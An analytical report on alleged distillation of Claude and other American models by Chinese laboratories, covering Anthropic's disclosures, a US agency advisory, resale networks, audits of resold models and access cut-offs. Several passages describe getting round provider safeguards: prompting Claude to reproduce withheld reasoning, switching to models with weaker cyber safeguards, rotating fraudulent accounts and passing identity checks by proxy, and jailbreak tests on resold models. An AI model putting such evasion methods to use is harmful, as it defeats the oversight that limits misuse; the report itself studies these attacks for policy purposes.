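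Anthropic gave the most detail. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Using request metadata, it traced DeepSeek's traffic to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans.

DeepSeek's share was small but specialised. It had Claude grade answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

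Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newest model was worth switching to, although weaker teacher models often work as well as the best one in laboratory experiments. This is a reason to think that withholding a new model hinders copiers somewhat.

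### Why Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba differ

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about a much larger campaign. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that the letter accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic did not reconcile the two figures.

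The different dates could explain the whole gap, but only if Alibaba more than tripled its average pace for eight weeks, five of them after Reuters had published the accusation. The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. Even if all of the letter's 28.8 million exchanges fell within the overlap, about 122 million would be left for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or 2.2 million a day. The letter's figure averages 640,000 a day. Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, so the higher pace is possible.

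Anthropic may also have recognised more of the May traffic as Alibaba's after sending the letter. It describes two main pools of accounts, and says that Alibaba quickly moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which would make it hard to assign traffic to one company. Both explanations are probably partly right.

The letter reports almost 25,000 accounts, compared with just over 3,500 at the peak, probably because it counted every account Alibaba used in six weeks, including those Anthropic had closed. The later figure counts accounts in use at one time. Based on these figures, accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each in the spring and about 850 at the peak.

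Alibaba mainly wanted Claude's reasoning traces on programming and other long tasks. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train three versions of Qwen, from 3.5 to 3.7. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build training environments and research new model designs, which is closer to ordinary use than to distillation.

### The other laboratories in the September report

In September, Anthropic accused seven laboratories of collecting Claude's answers. It said two of them, Moonshot and DeepSeek, also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

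Regional blocks are supposed to exclude some of these customers. One, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. Another handled data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. They didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic could see what they were doing only because their requests reached its servers, and no American company would have known if they had used a downloaded model instead.

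Xiaomi replayed its customers' coding sessions through Claude to make training data. Most of this traffic began just as a free trial of a Xiaomi model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect sessions. Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already taken, and to judge, filter and write other training material.

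The last two cases have no counts. SenseTime paid data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own transfer station through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that it exists to collect users' exchanges with those models.

### The joint advisory and its dates

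On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They did not publish their evidence, but their advisory is the broadest account of the campaigns because it covers models from four American developers and the agencies can draw on intelligence that companies lack.

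It also contains a serious error. NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve teachers came out later:

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash previews | spring 2025 |
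| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | end of September 2025 |

DeepSeek could not have used any of these models to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant later updates, since DeepSeek released new versions of both models during 2025 and could have trained the May 2025 update of R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7. But later updates don't explain the inclusion of Sonnet 4.5, which was released after the period the agencies give. Perhaps the agencies had a list of every model DeepSeek had queried over a longer period and linked it to DeepSeek's two best-known models.

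A smaller oddity is that the agencies list gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use, among Moonshot's teacher models. They also say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so they can only mean an update to M2.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September account does not confirm this. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a senior White House official had made the same accusation in July. Anthropic wrote that one distillation case had involved Fable, but the only attempt on Fable it described was a failed one by Zhipu. Its account of Moonshot is about the Opus models.

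The list still includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available before V3 and fit what Microsoft reportedly saw in 2024. The mistakes make the advisory unreliable on which teacher model trained which student model, but they are only a weak reason to doubt that DeepSeek copied.

### The record in date order

The rows follow the order in which the accusations became public, except that the 2024 observation comes first. A dash means the source gives no figure.

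| Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | What the accused sought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2024 | — | — | OpenAI outputs in bulk | Just Security |
| DeepSeek | before February 2026 | — | — | OpenAI outputs for training | Just Security |
| DeepSeek | before February 2026 | over 150,000 | — | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | before February 2026 | over 3.4 million | hundreds | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Anthropic, February |
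| MiniMax | before February 2026 | over 13 million | — | Agentic coding, tool use | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | — | Freifeld |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Coding sessions, judging answers | Anthropic, September |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 at peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic, September |
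| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 for relayed requests | Reasoning traces, answers for its customers | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation | Cleaning of traces, grading, cyber skills | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | — | Reasoning traces, answers for its customers | Anthropic, September |
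| SenseTime | — | — | — | Bought records of conversations | Anthropic, September |
| MiniMax | — | — | — | Records from its own resale service | Anthropic, September |
| Six companies | since late 2024 | "millions" | — | Reasoning, coding, agentic and writing skills | NSA, CISA and FBI |

Copying probably grew between Anthropic's two reports, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how fast. DeepSeek's count in this table rose about eightyfold. However, Anthropic gave no dates for the February campaigns, and by September it had better detectors and was searching harder. The later counts also seem to include requests that the laboratories passed on for their customers.

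Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures. It published the first set with an argument for tighter export controls on chips, and sent the Alibaba letter shortly before a Senate hearing on AI. It also has some reason not to exaggerate, because it is embarrassing to have let through 151 million exchanges. The larger bias is probably in who appears in the table. American developers distil too, as Musk admitted of xAI, but no company has published a count of exchanges for an American copier. And nothing in the teacher's logs distinguishes a laboratory that buys conversation records from the customers who had the conversations.

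### What a count of exchanges leaves out

An exchange is one request and one reply, and some exchanges are far more useful to a copier than others. Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns comes to roughly 9,000 to 24,000 tokens per exchange. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long, they totaled 1.4 trillion to 3.6 trillion tokens, several hundred times the 4 billion or so that Epoch AI thought a copier would need.

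Much of this volume was presumably repetition, because a model working as an agent makes many calls to finish one task and usually resends the earlier steps each time. At 50 calls per task, for example, 151 million exchanges would be about 3 million tasks. Other exchanges never became examples for a student model to imitate. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean material it already had. One laboratory that Anthropic does not name sent more than 12,000 requests just to test different ways of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning.

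A campaign that collected few exchanges could still have been harmful. In the *s1* experiment, training on 1,000 well-chosen traces nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics exam, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report could have included many such sets. Anthropic says that its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also reports that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training data hardly mentions those subjects. Anthropic did not publish the measurements for these findings with the report.

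### How copiers reacted to obstacles

The campaigns provide some direct evidence that safeguards on one model shift distillation to others. According to Anthropic, after Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

This looks like a success for Anthropic, but a much smaller one for the world. Zhipu lost access to the model it preferred to distill, but still collected cyber training data before releasing GLM-5.3. Restricting one model pushes copiers towards the least protected model that is good enough, so restrictions work best if every leading developer adopts similar ones.

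Narrow access appears to have worked better. As of September, Anthropic had not seen anyone attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it gives only to selected organisations. An attempt might have escaped notice, but it would have required a vetted account, and millions of requests would be hard to hide among so few customers. This is the clearest sign in the record that restricting access can reduce the outputs available for distillation. It doesn't show that restrictions reduced copying overall, since the same laboratories were distilling Opus.

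Closing accounts was less effective. Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready, and in February Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one it lost.

These disclosures cannot show whether exclusion caused the distillation, because every company in the table was already shut out and there is no comparable group of Chinese laboratories with lawful access. They do indicate that the companies wanted more than training data. Alibaba used Claude for research and engineering, MiniMax for its internal programming, and SenseTime to write the software that prepared its distilled data. Lawful access would have met the ordinary part of this demand, but not the demand for reasoning traces, which Anthropic does not sell to anyone.

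### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

The three US agencies make the strongest claim on this subject. They call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development rather than a supplement, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

The scale of the campaigns is poor evidence for that conclusion, because the data was cheap enough to be worth buying for a small benefit. Toner argued in her Senate testimony that several other factors are at least as important. Chinese researchers are themselves innovative, and Chinese companies may also gain from hacking, disloyal employees and ideas that people bring with them when they change jobs. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but a developer still has to carry out the rest.

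The White House had made a more modest claim five months earlier. NSTM-4, a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" campaigns. But according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios also said that the copiers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models. ASIS International quotes the memorandum's narrower concern that copiers could release cheap products that seem comparable on selected tests. If he is right, a company could still depend heavily on distillation, but it would have a harder time keeping up with the frontier than the word "core" suggests.

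The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete. DeepSeek states in its technical report that the $5.6 million covers only the final training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. But distilled data is cheap, so buying it would not have changed the total much. If DeepSeek distilled, it avoided the far larger expense of building the teacher model.

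Sokhansanj's point that DeepSeek built strong models with little recorded use of Claude has weakened since July, when the company had 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks. It is now hard to describe DeepSeek as a light user. But those exchanges came after the models that made it well known, so they cannot explain how strong those models were.

The most useful evidence would be a case in which a company that relied on distillation lost access to the models it was copying. Something like this may have happened in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective.

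If that is right, a flagship model relied on distillation enough that losing it delayed the release. But this is one anonymous person's account of one delay, and people at a company with a late product have a motive to blame outsiders. Z.ai could also still produce a competitive model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model a quarter of the size, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match much larger models.

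Computing power may be the tighter limit. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The same source thought this could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. People familiar with Moonshot expected that if it lost all overseas computing power, the time between its major releases would grow from the usual six months to a year or more. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the US government and American developers. It will be difficult to separate the effects of these two pressures on the next generation of Chinese models because they are arriving at the same time.

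On balance, Toner's position fits the evidence better than the agencies'. Distillation probably saves these companies time and gives them particular skills, especially in agentic coding. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. The material the agencies published in September does not show this either.

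### China's replies

China's Ministry of Commerce first replied on 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that some Chinese models already led the world. The timing argument has some force against the idea that a developer trained a whole model on a new teacher's answers, but less against the idea that it added those answers late in training. MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its requests.

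China's Ministry of Commerce issued its second reply on 9 September, the day after the advisory. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models. It also offered talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

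The ministry is right that American developers learn from Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did from Kimi. But Moonshot permits this by publishing Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's answers. In its two statements, the ministry did not answer the more specific charges about false identities, stolen payment cards and requests sent to Claude without customers' knowledge.

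The ministry addressed access in one passage of its September reply. It called broad geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair terms and suggested that the advisory was meant to justify them. The ministry objected to the exclusion itself but did not say that exclusion leads Chinese companies to distil.

### Whether distillation is theft

Existing law provides little support for calling distillation theft, though American politicians often do. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the main kinds of intellectual property. Copyright can protect a model's software, but a distiller never sees that software. Text written by a model generally has no copyright because it has no human author. Patents don't help because training on a model's answers does not copy a patented method.

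A trade-secret claim is more plausible. Courts protect information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and ordinary answers don't qualify because any customer can get them. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website. Sokhansanj doubts that the case extends to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code.

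He made an exception for full reasoning traces that a developer does not show to customers. In July 2026 he wrote that obtaining those would change the case, but that there was no evidence anyone had done so. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a way to make Claude reproduce reasoning that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and that Alibaba and Zhipu had also collected traces. Anthropic now has a better argument that the copiers took a secret, and its use of summaries and encryption is evidence that it tried to keep the reasoning secret. It would still have to persuade a court that the text Claude produced on request was the hidden reasoning and not a new account of it.

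The way copiers gain access is easier to challenge in court. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld computer-crime convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get records from a public website. Using stolen API keys, as Anthropic says resellers do, seems similar. A company that only breaks the terms of its own account faces much less legal risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that misusing permitted access is not usually a crime under the same statute. Even people who use stolen credentials run little risk if they stay in China, since American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment there.

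### Penalties so far

The US government has threatened many measures but imposed very few. On 23 April 2026, the White House promised in NSTM-4 to share information with developers, help them write best practices and "explore a range of measures" against the companies responsible. A day later, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

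Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The bill covers closed-source models owned by Americans. The government would have 180 days to identify the companies behind distillation campaigns and the networks that supply their accounts, and would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add each attacker to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before exporting to anyone on it. The president could also freeze a company's assets.

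The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It seems to have stalled after that. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). In October, Johnson described a newer bipartisan proposal (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). It would have NIST, the government's standards agency, write guidance to help developers defend against distillation, but it would not punish anyone.

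The administration could use the Entity List without a new law, and it came close to listing DeepSeek. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved the listing, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had listed no company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, a label Alibaba is contesting, but distillation was not the stated ground.

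Adding a company to the Entity List would probably not stop much copying on its own. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Zhipu still queried Claude through 273 fraudulent accounts in June 2026.

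## The resale market for blocked models

The resale trade is the most direct link between denying access and distillation. A Chinese developer can send questions through the middlemen who serve ordinary users or, according to some reports, buy records of what those users asked.

The main fieldwork is Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, which ChinaTalk published in May 2026. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, relied on public postings, informal conversations and desk research. Uren largely summarises Qian's findings, so Uren's account doesn't independently corroborate them. CNAS also cites Qian, but added its own internet scan.

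### The supply chain

Few merchants run the whole business. Some collect accounts in bulk, while others supply foreign phone numbers or payment cards. The transfer station pools the accounts, forwards customers' requests to the American developer and takes payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. If a station shuts down, its suppliers and customers can move to a new one, which Qian says can start up within hours.

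Setting up a station takes little technical skill. CNAS describes two open-source programs, One-API and New-API, that manage pools of accounts and bill customers. Legitimate businesses also use them. CNAS's scan found unusually many installations in Hong Kong and Singapore, and Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026.

Buyers include students, academics, hobbyists, companies that use Claude internally, developers who build it into their own apps, and smaller resellers, but nobody has counted them by type. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes start-ups and professionals who want steadier access. The top Claude reseller that CNAS found on Chinese shopping platforms had more than 50,000 transactions. Another service, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients.

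In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that agents now recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks in person, and points to an earlier black market in which iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. If a verified Claude identity cost $30, a reseller would pay about $1 a day for it on an account that lasted a month, but the full $30 on an account that Anthropic closed within a day. Closing accounts quickly may therefore hurt resellers more than stricter checks at sign-up. The people recruited to pass the checks also risk having their identities reused for financial fraud.

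### How resellers undercut the official price

Resellers usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1, which is 14% of the official price at about 7 yuan to the dollar. Chinese developers call the business model "one fish, three meals", because a reseller can profit from cheap accounts, from cheating customers and from selling customers' data.

Resellers get cheap accounts partly through the developers' own promotions and pricing. They collect free trial credits, misuse educational and corporate discounts, and split one $200 monthly subscription among several customers. A subscription can cover far more use than $200 would buy through the API. If it covered $2,000 worth of tokens at API prices, a reseller charging 14% of that would take in $280 and make $80. Some resellers also use stolen payment cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Willison (2026), summarising an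 investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers route requests through companies' unprotected customer-support bots.

Qian argues that cheap accounts and cheating don't fully explain prices of 5% to 10% of the official rate, and that resellers must also be selling logs of customers' questions and the model's answers. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers' real profit comes from these logs.

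However, a very low price is weak evidence that a reseller sells its customers' data, because free cloud credit can be a simpler explanation. *Free tokens for sale*, from the identity-security company Okta, describes Poison Claude, an English-language reseller that charges similar prices (5% to 15% of the official rate). The reseller says on its website that it pools cloud accounts that come with free credit, such as a $100 bonus from Amazon. Selling that $100 of credit at 10% of the official rate brings in $10, so the reseller profits without selling any logs if the account costs it less than $10.

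### What customers get for their money

Customers can't see which model produces their responses, so a reseller can charge for Claude Opus and serve a cheaper model. Three audits have compared resold models with the official versions.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 resale services that 187 academic papers had used, and tested three of them in late 2025. Qian mistakenly says it audited all 17. All three sold the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). The audit compared each endpoint's answers with those of known models, and 11 of the 24 (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised.

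That figure overstates how often customers got something cheaper. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 appeared to be an open model with 9 billion parameters, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on the AIME mathematics exam. A model that small could hardly score that well, so the identification was probably wrong.

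In the audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a medical exam through Google's API but averaged 37% through the resellers. All three endpoints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the resellers may not have swapped the model, though Qian cites the result as evidence that they did. *Real Money, Fake Models* suggests that the resellers may have reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, developed a more reliable test of a model's identity. They ask a model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions it repeatedly answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. A different model is unlikely to give all the same answers. In their trials, this test rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints, while the identification tool from the earlier audit wrongly rejected 5.

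Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own recorded answers 1.3% of the time when Fang and colleagues used a trusted source. It disagreed 43.8% of the time through one reseller and 13.4% through another. The smaller figure might mean that the reseller swaps the model for only some requests. If *a* is the real model's rate of disagreement, *b* is the substitute's and *m* is the rate the auditor observes, the share of requests that go to the substitute is

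*π* = (*m* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

In the comparisons, other models disagreed with the recorded answers on roughly 21% to 56% of such questions. If substitution caused the whole difference, then with *m* at 13.4% the share is between about a fifth and two thirds.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six platforms, including two borderline cases. Six of the seven were Claude models, and none of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints were flagged. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

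*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026), the newest audit, tested 20 English-language services from the United States. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed noticeably from the official model's, compared with two of the other ten. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. In repeat tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 results changed, so a service that passes once may fail the next time.

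| Audit | Services | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | 3 | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 6 | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 | 36 | 14 (39%) |

None of these samples was random, and factors other than a cheaper model, such as altered settings or hidden instructions, can trigger a flag. The audits can also miss real substitutions. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from Luna, a cheaper related model, triggered a flag only 4% of the time.

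Some resellers also report more tokens than customers use. For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did, and at least one charged for the excess. At $5 per million tokens, the official input price of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, an extra 60,000 tokens would add 30 cents to a request, which could easily cancel the discount on a short question.

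### From customers' questions to training data

A transfer station has to handle the full text of every request and answer, so it can easily save a copy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the service ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the model's provider, which makes the conversation readable on the service's own machine.

If the station sells its copies to a model developer, denying access has helped to create training data, because no middleman would have had a copy to sell if the users had bought access directly. The developer never has to contact Anthropic or OpenAI, so closing its accounts would not stop it from getting the data.

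The sale of logs is the step with the weakest evidence. In May, Qian wrote that systematic harvesting and sale of logs "remains unverified", but the same article says that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". The stronger claim is based on statements from Chinese developers and on public datasets of Claude's reasoning whose origin is unclear. Uren treats the sale of logs as established, and Okta describes it as an important source of revenue, but both rely on ChinaTalk.

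Anthropic's September accusations against SenseTime and MiniMax make the mechanism much more credible. But the accusations come only from Anthropic, and the vendors that supplied SenseTime may have had sources other than transfer stations.

It is impossible to say how much of the known distillation used purchased logs. Anthropic has counted more than 200 million exchanges in the campaigns it disclosed, but has not identified any of them as records that a laboratory bought. Laboratories seem to have sent most of the counted requests themselves, sometimes through resellers' accounts. But purchased logs could be common without appearing in Anthropic's count.

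Resellers could easily collect enough text. If each customer received a million tokens of answers a month, 4,000 customers would receive 4 billion tokens in a month, about the amount Epoch AI estimated a copier would need. But the text may not be good enough, because ordinary logs contain only summaries of Claude's reasoning, not the full traces that Alibaba and others wanted. Customers also ask whatever they need, and in the 2023 experiments, models trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

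Records of coding agents are probably the most valuable, because they contain long tasks, the tools the model used and evidence of whether the code worked. In the *PassNet* experiment, fewer than 4,000 task records closed most of a smaller model's gap with the frontier on one kind of programming. But a log labelled "Claude Opus" may contain a cheaper model's answers. Because swapping models makes the logs worse, a reseller that wants to sell good ones has a reason to provide the real model.

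### Would cheap resale exist without a regional block?

Some of this resale market would exist without access restrictions. Poison Claude advertises in English, and Okta found more than half a dozen similar offers on underground forums and messaging platforms. Wu and colleagues found ten discounted services that accepted customers in the United States, where anyone can buy these models directly. People use such services to save money, and some also want to hide their identity.

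However, the block probably makes the market much larger. Poison Claude had 881 users, and another English-language service had fewer than 1,000. Okta judges that Chinese-language offers are more numerous and much larger in scale, and Willison also describes the trade as mostly Chinese. Tighter budgets may explain part of the difference, since Qian describes China's AI sector as short of capital.

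Some of the demand is for models that are not blocked. All three services in *Real Money, Fake Models* also sold DeepSeek's models, which American access rules do not restrict. A Chinese user quoted in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* noticed the trade growing from mid-2024, more than a year before Anthropic's ownership rule, so that rule did not create the market, though it may have brought in new customers.

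Even if American developers lifted their blocks, they would need Beijing's approval to enter the Chinese market, because China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian notes that transfer stations usually operate without that approval, and that the authorities show little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models. A lawful Claude service would probably face stricter enforcement than the resellers, and would have to compete with them at about seven times their price.

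Cutting off the resellers' cheap supply might therefore reduce resale more than lifting the block would. American developers and cloud companies could offer less free credit, verify new accounts more carefully and stop people from sharing subscriptions. These measures would raise resellers' costs in every country but also make trials less generous for honest customers.

The block is less clearly to blame for the sale of logs than for the size of the market. Services such as OpenRouter, which lawfully connect customers to many models, handle the same readable text. Okta warns that English-language resellers could sell their customers' prompts, but reports no case of it. Logs could be sold even where access is lawful, but a block pushes more people towards sellers who have no contract with the developer and little reputation to lose.

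### What safeguards lose

*Real Money, Fake Models* compared the safety of resold and official models by trying known techniques for getting round refusals and scoring the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The resold models were safer in some tests and less safe in others. With one technique, resold Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67 and the official version 0.90. With another, one reseller's GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 and the official version 0.02. If a reseller has substituted a different model, the customer gets that model's refusal training.

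Developers lose much more of their ability to track one person over time. An account in a reseller's pool may carry many customers' requests, with each customer's requests spread over many accounts. Someone could divide a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, and no single account would contain enough of them to raise suspicion. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across conversations, once exposed a network of spam accounts because their prompts were so similar. Qian points out that a carefully divided project would be much harder to spot.

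Closing an account also becomes a poor punishment, because it interrupts service for the reseller's honest customers while the person responsible continues through another account. The developer can't easily warn a victim or help the police either, because only the reseller might know who sent the request.

People have misused resold access, though Qian's example of a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon is hypothetical. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers used the service to make deepfake images of people without their consent. According to CNAS, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Microsoft identified the sellers, so resale does not always prevent tracing, but a lawsuit is much slower than closing a customer's account.

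Resale may also give other governments information that the developer can no longer get. CNAS warns that some transfer stations send traffic through Chinese state-linked telecoms companies, which must cooperate with the security services. Those companies would normally carry only encrypted text, but a transfer station in China has a readable copy of the text and is subject to the same laws.

The invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers assumed that safeguards stop 90% of misuse through resale, as they do under supervised access, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose, as before, that half of denied users and half of refused users switch to open models. If one misuser in ten buys resold access, denial causes more harm only if safeguards stop less than about 27% of the misuse that passes through resellers. If one in four does, the threshold rises to about 71%. The audits measured how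 faithfully resellers deliver a model, but nobody has measured how many of their customers are misusers or how much harm monitoring would have prevented.

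## What happened when access was cut off

If losing access drives copying, copying should rise after a sudden cut-off, and rise more among those who lost access than among similar actors who kept it. OpenAI's block on China in 2024, Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 and the US order of June 2026 all have known dates, but none has a clean comparison group, and other things changed at the same time.

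### OpenAI's block on China in 2024

In June 2024 OpenAI told API users in China that it would block their traffic from 9 July. It had never officially sold the API there, so the block enforced an existing policy. Eligible Chinese businesses could still lawfully buy access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Within days, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu offered OpenAI's customers free tokens and help moving their software. But Chinese developers had been in a price war since May, when DeepSeek released a strong model at a very low price. Alibaba had cut some of its prices by as much as 97%. A start-up that changed suppliers that July might have done so even without the cutoff.

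Resale and copying also seem to have grown after the block. The Chinese user who noticed resale expanding dated the change to mid-2024. Microsoft's researchers saw the suspected DeepSeek extraction that autumn, and the NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's campaign to "at least late 2024". This timing is consistent with the block pushing people into the grey market, but also with rival developers having something new to copy in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024.

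The block probably helped resellers, since a programmer whose connection stops working needs another one straight away. The arrival of o1 seems to explain DeepSeek's actions better than the block does.

### Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025

Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, so its rule mainly affected their subsidiaries abroad. Zhipu again offered free tokens to customers who switched. In November 2025 the international version of Trae, a coding tool from TikTok's owner ByteDance, dropped Claude but kept models from OpenAI and Google. Trae's users therefore moved from one supervised American model to another, which cost Anthropic revenue and had little effect on safety.

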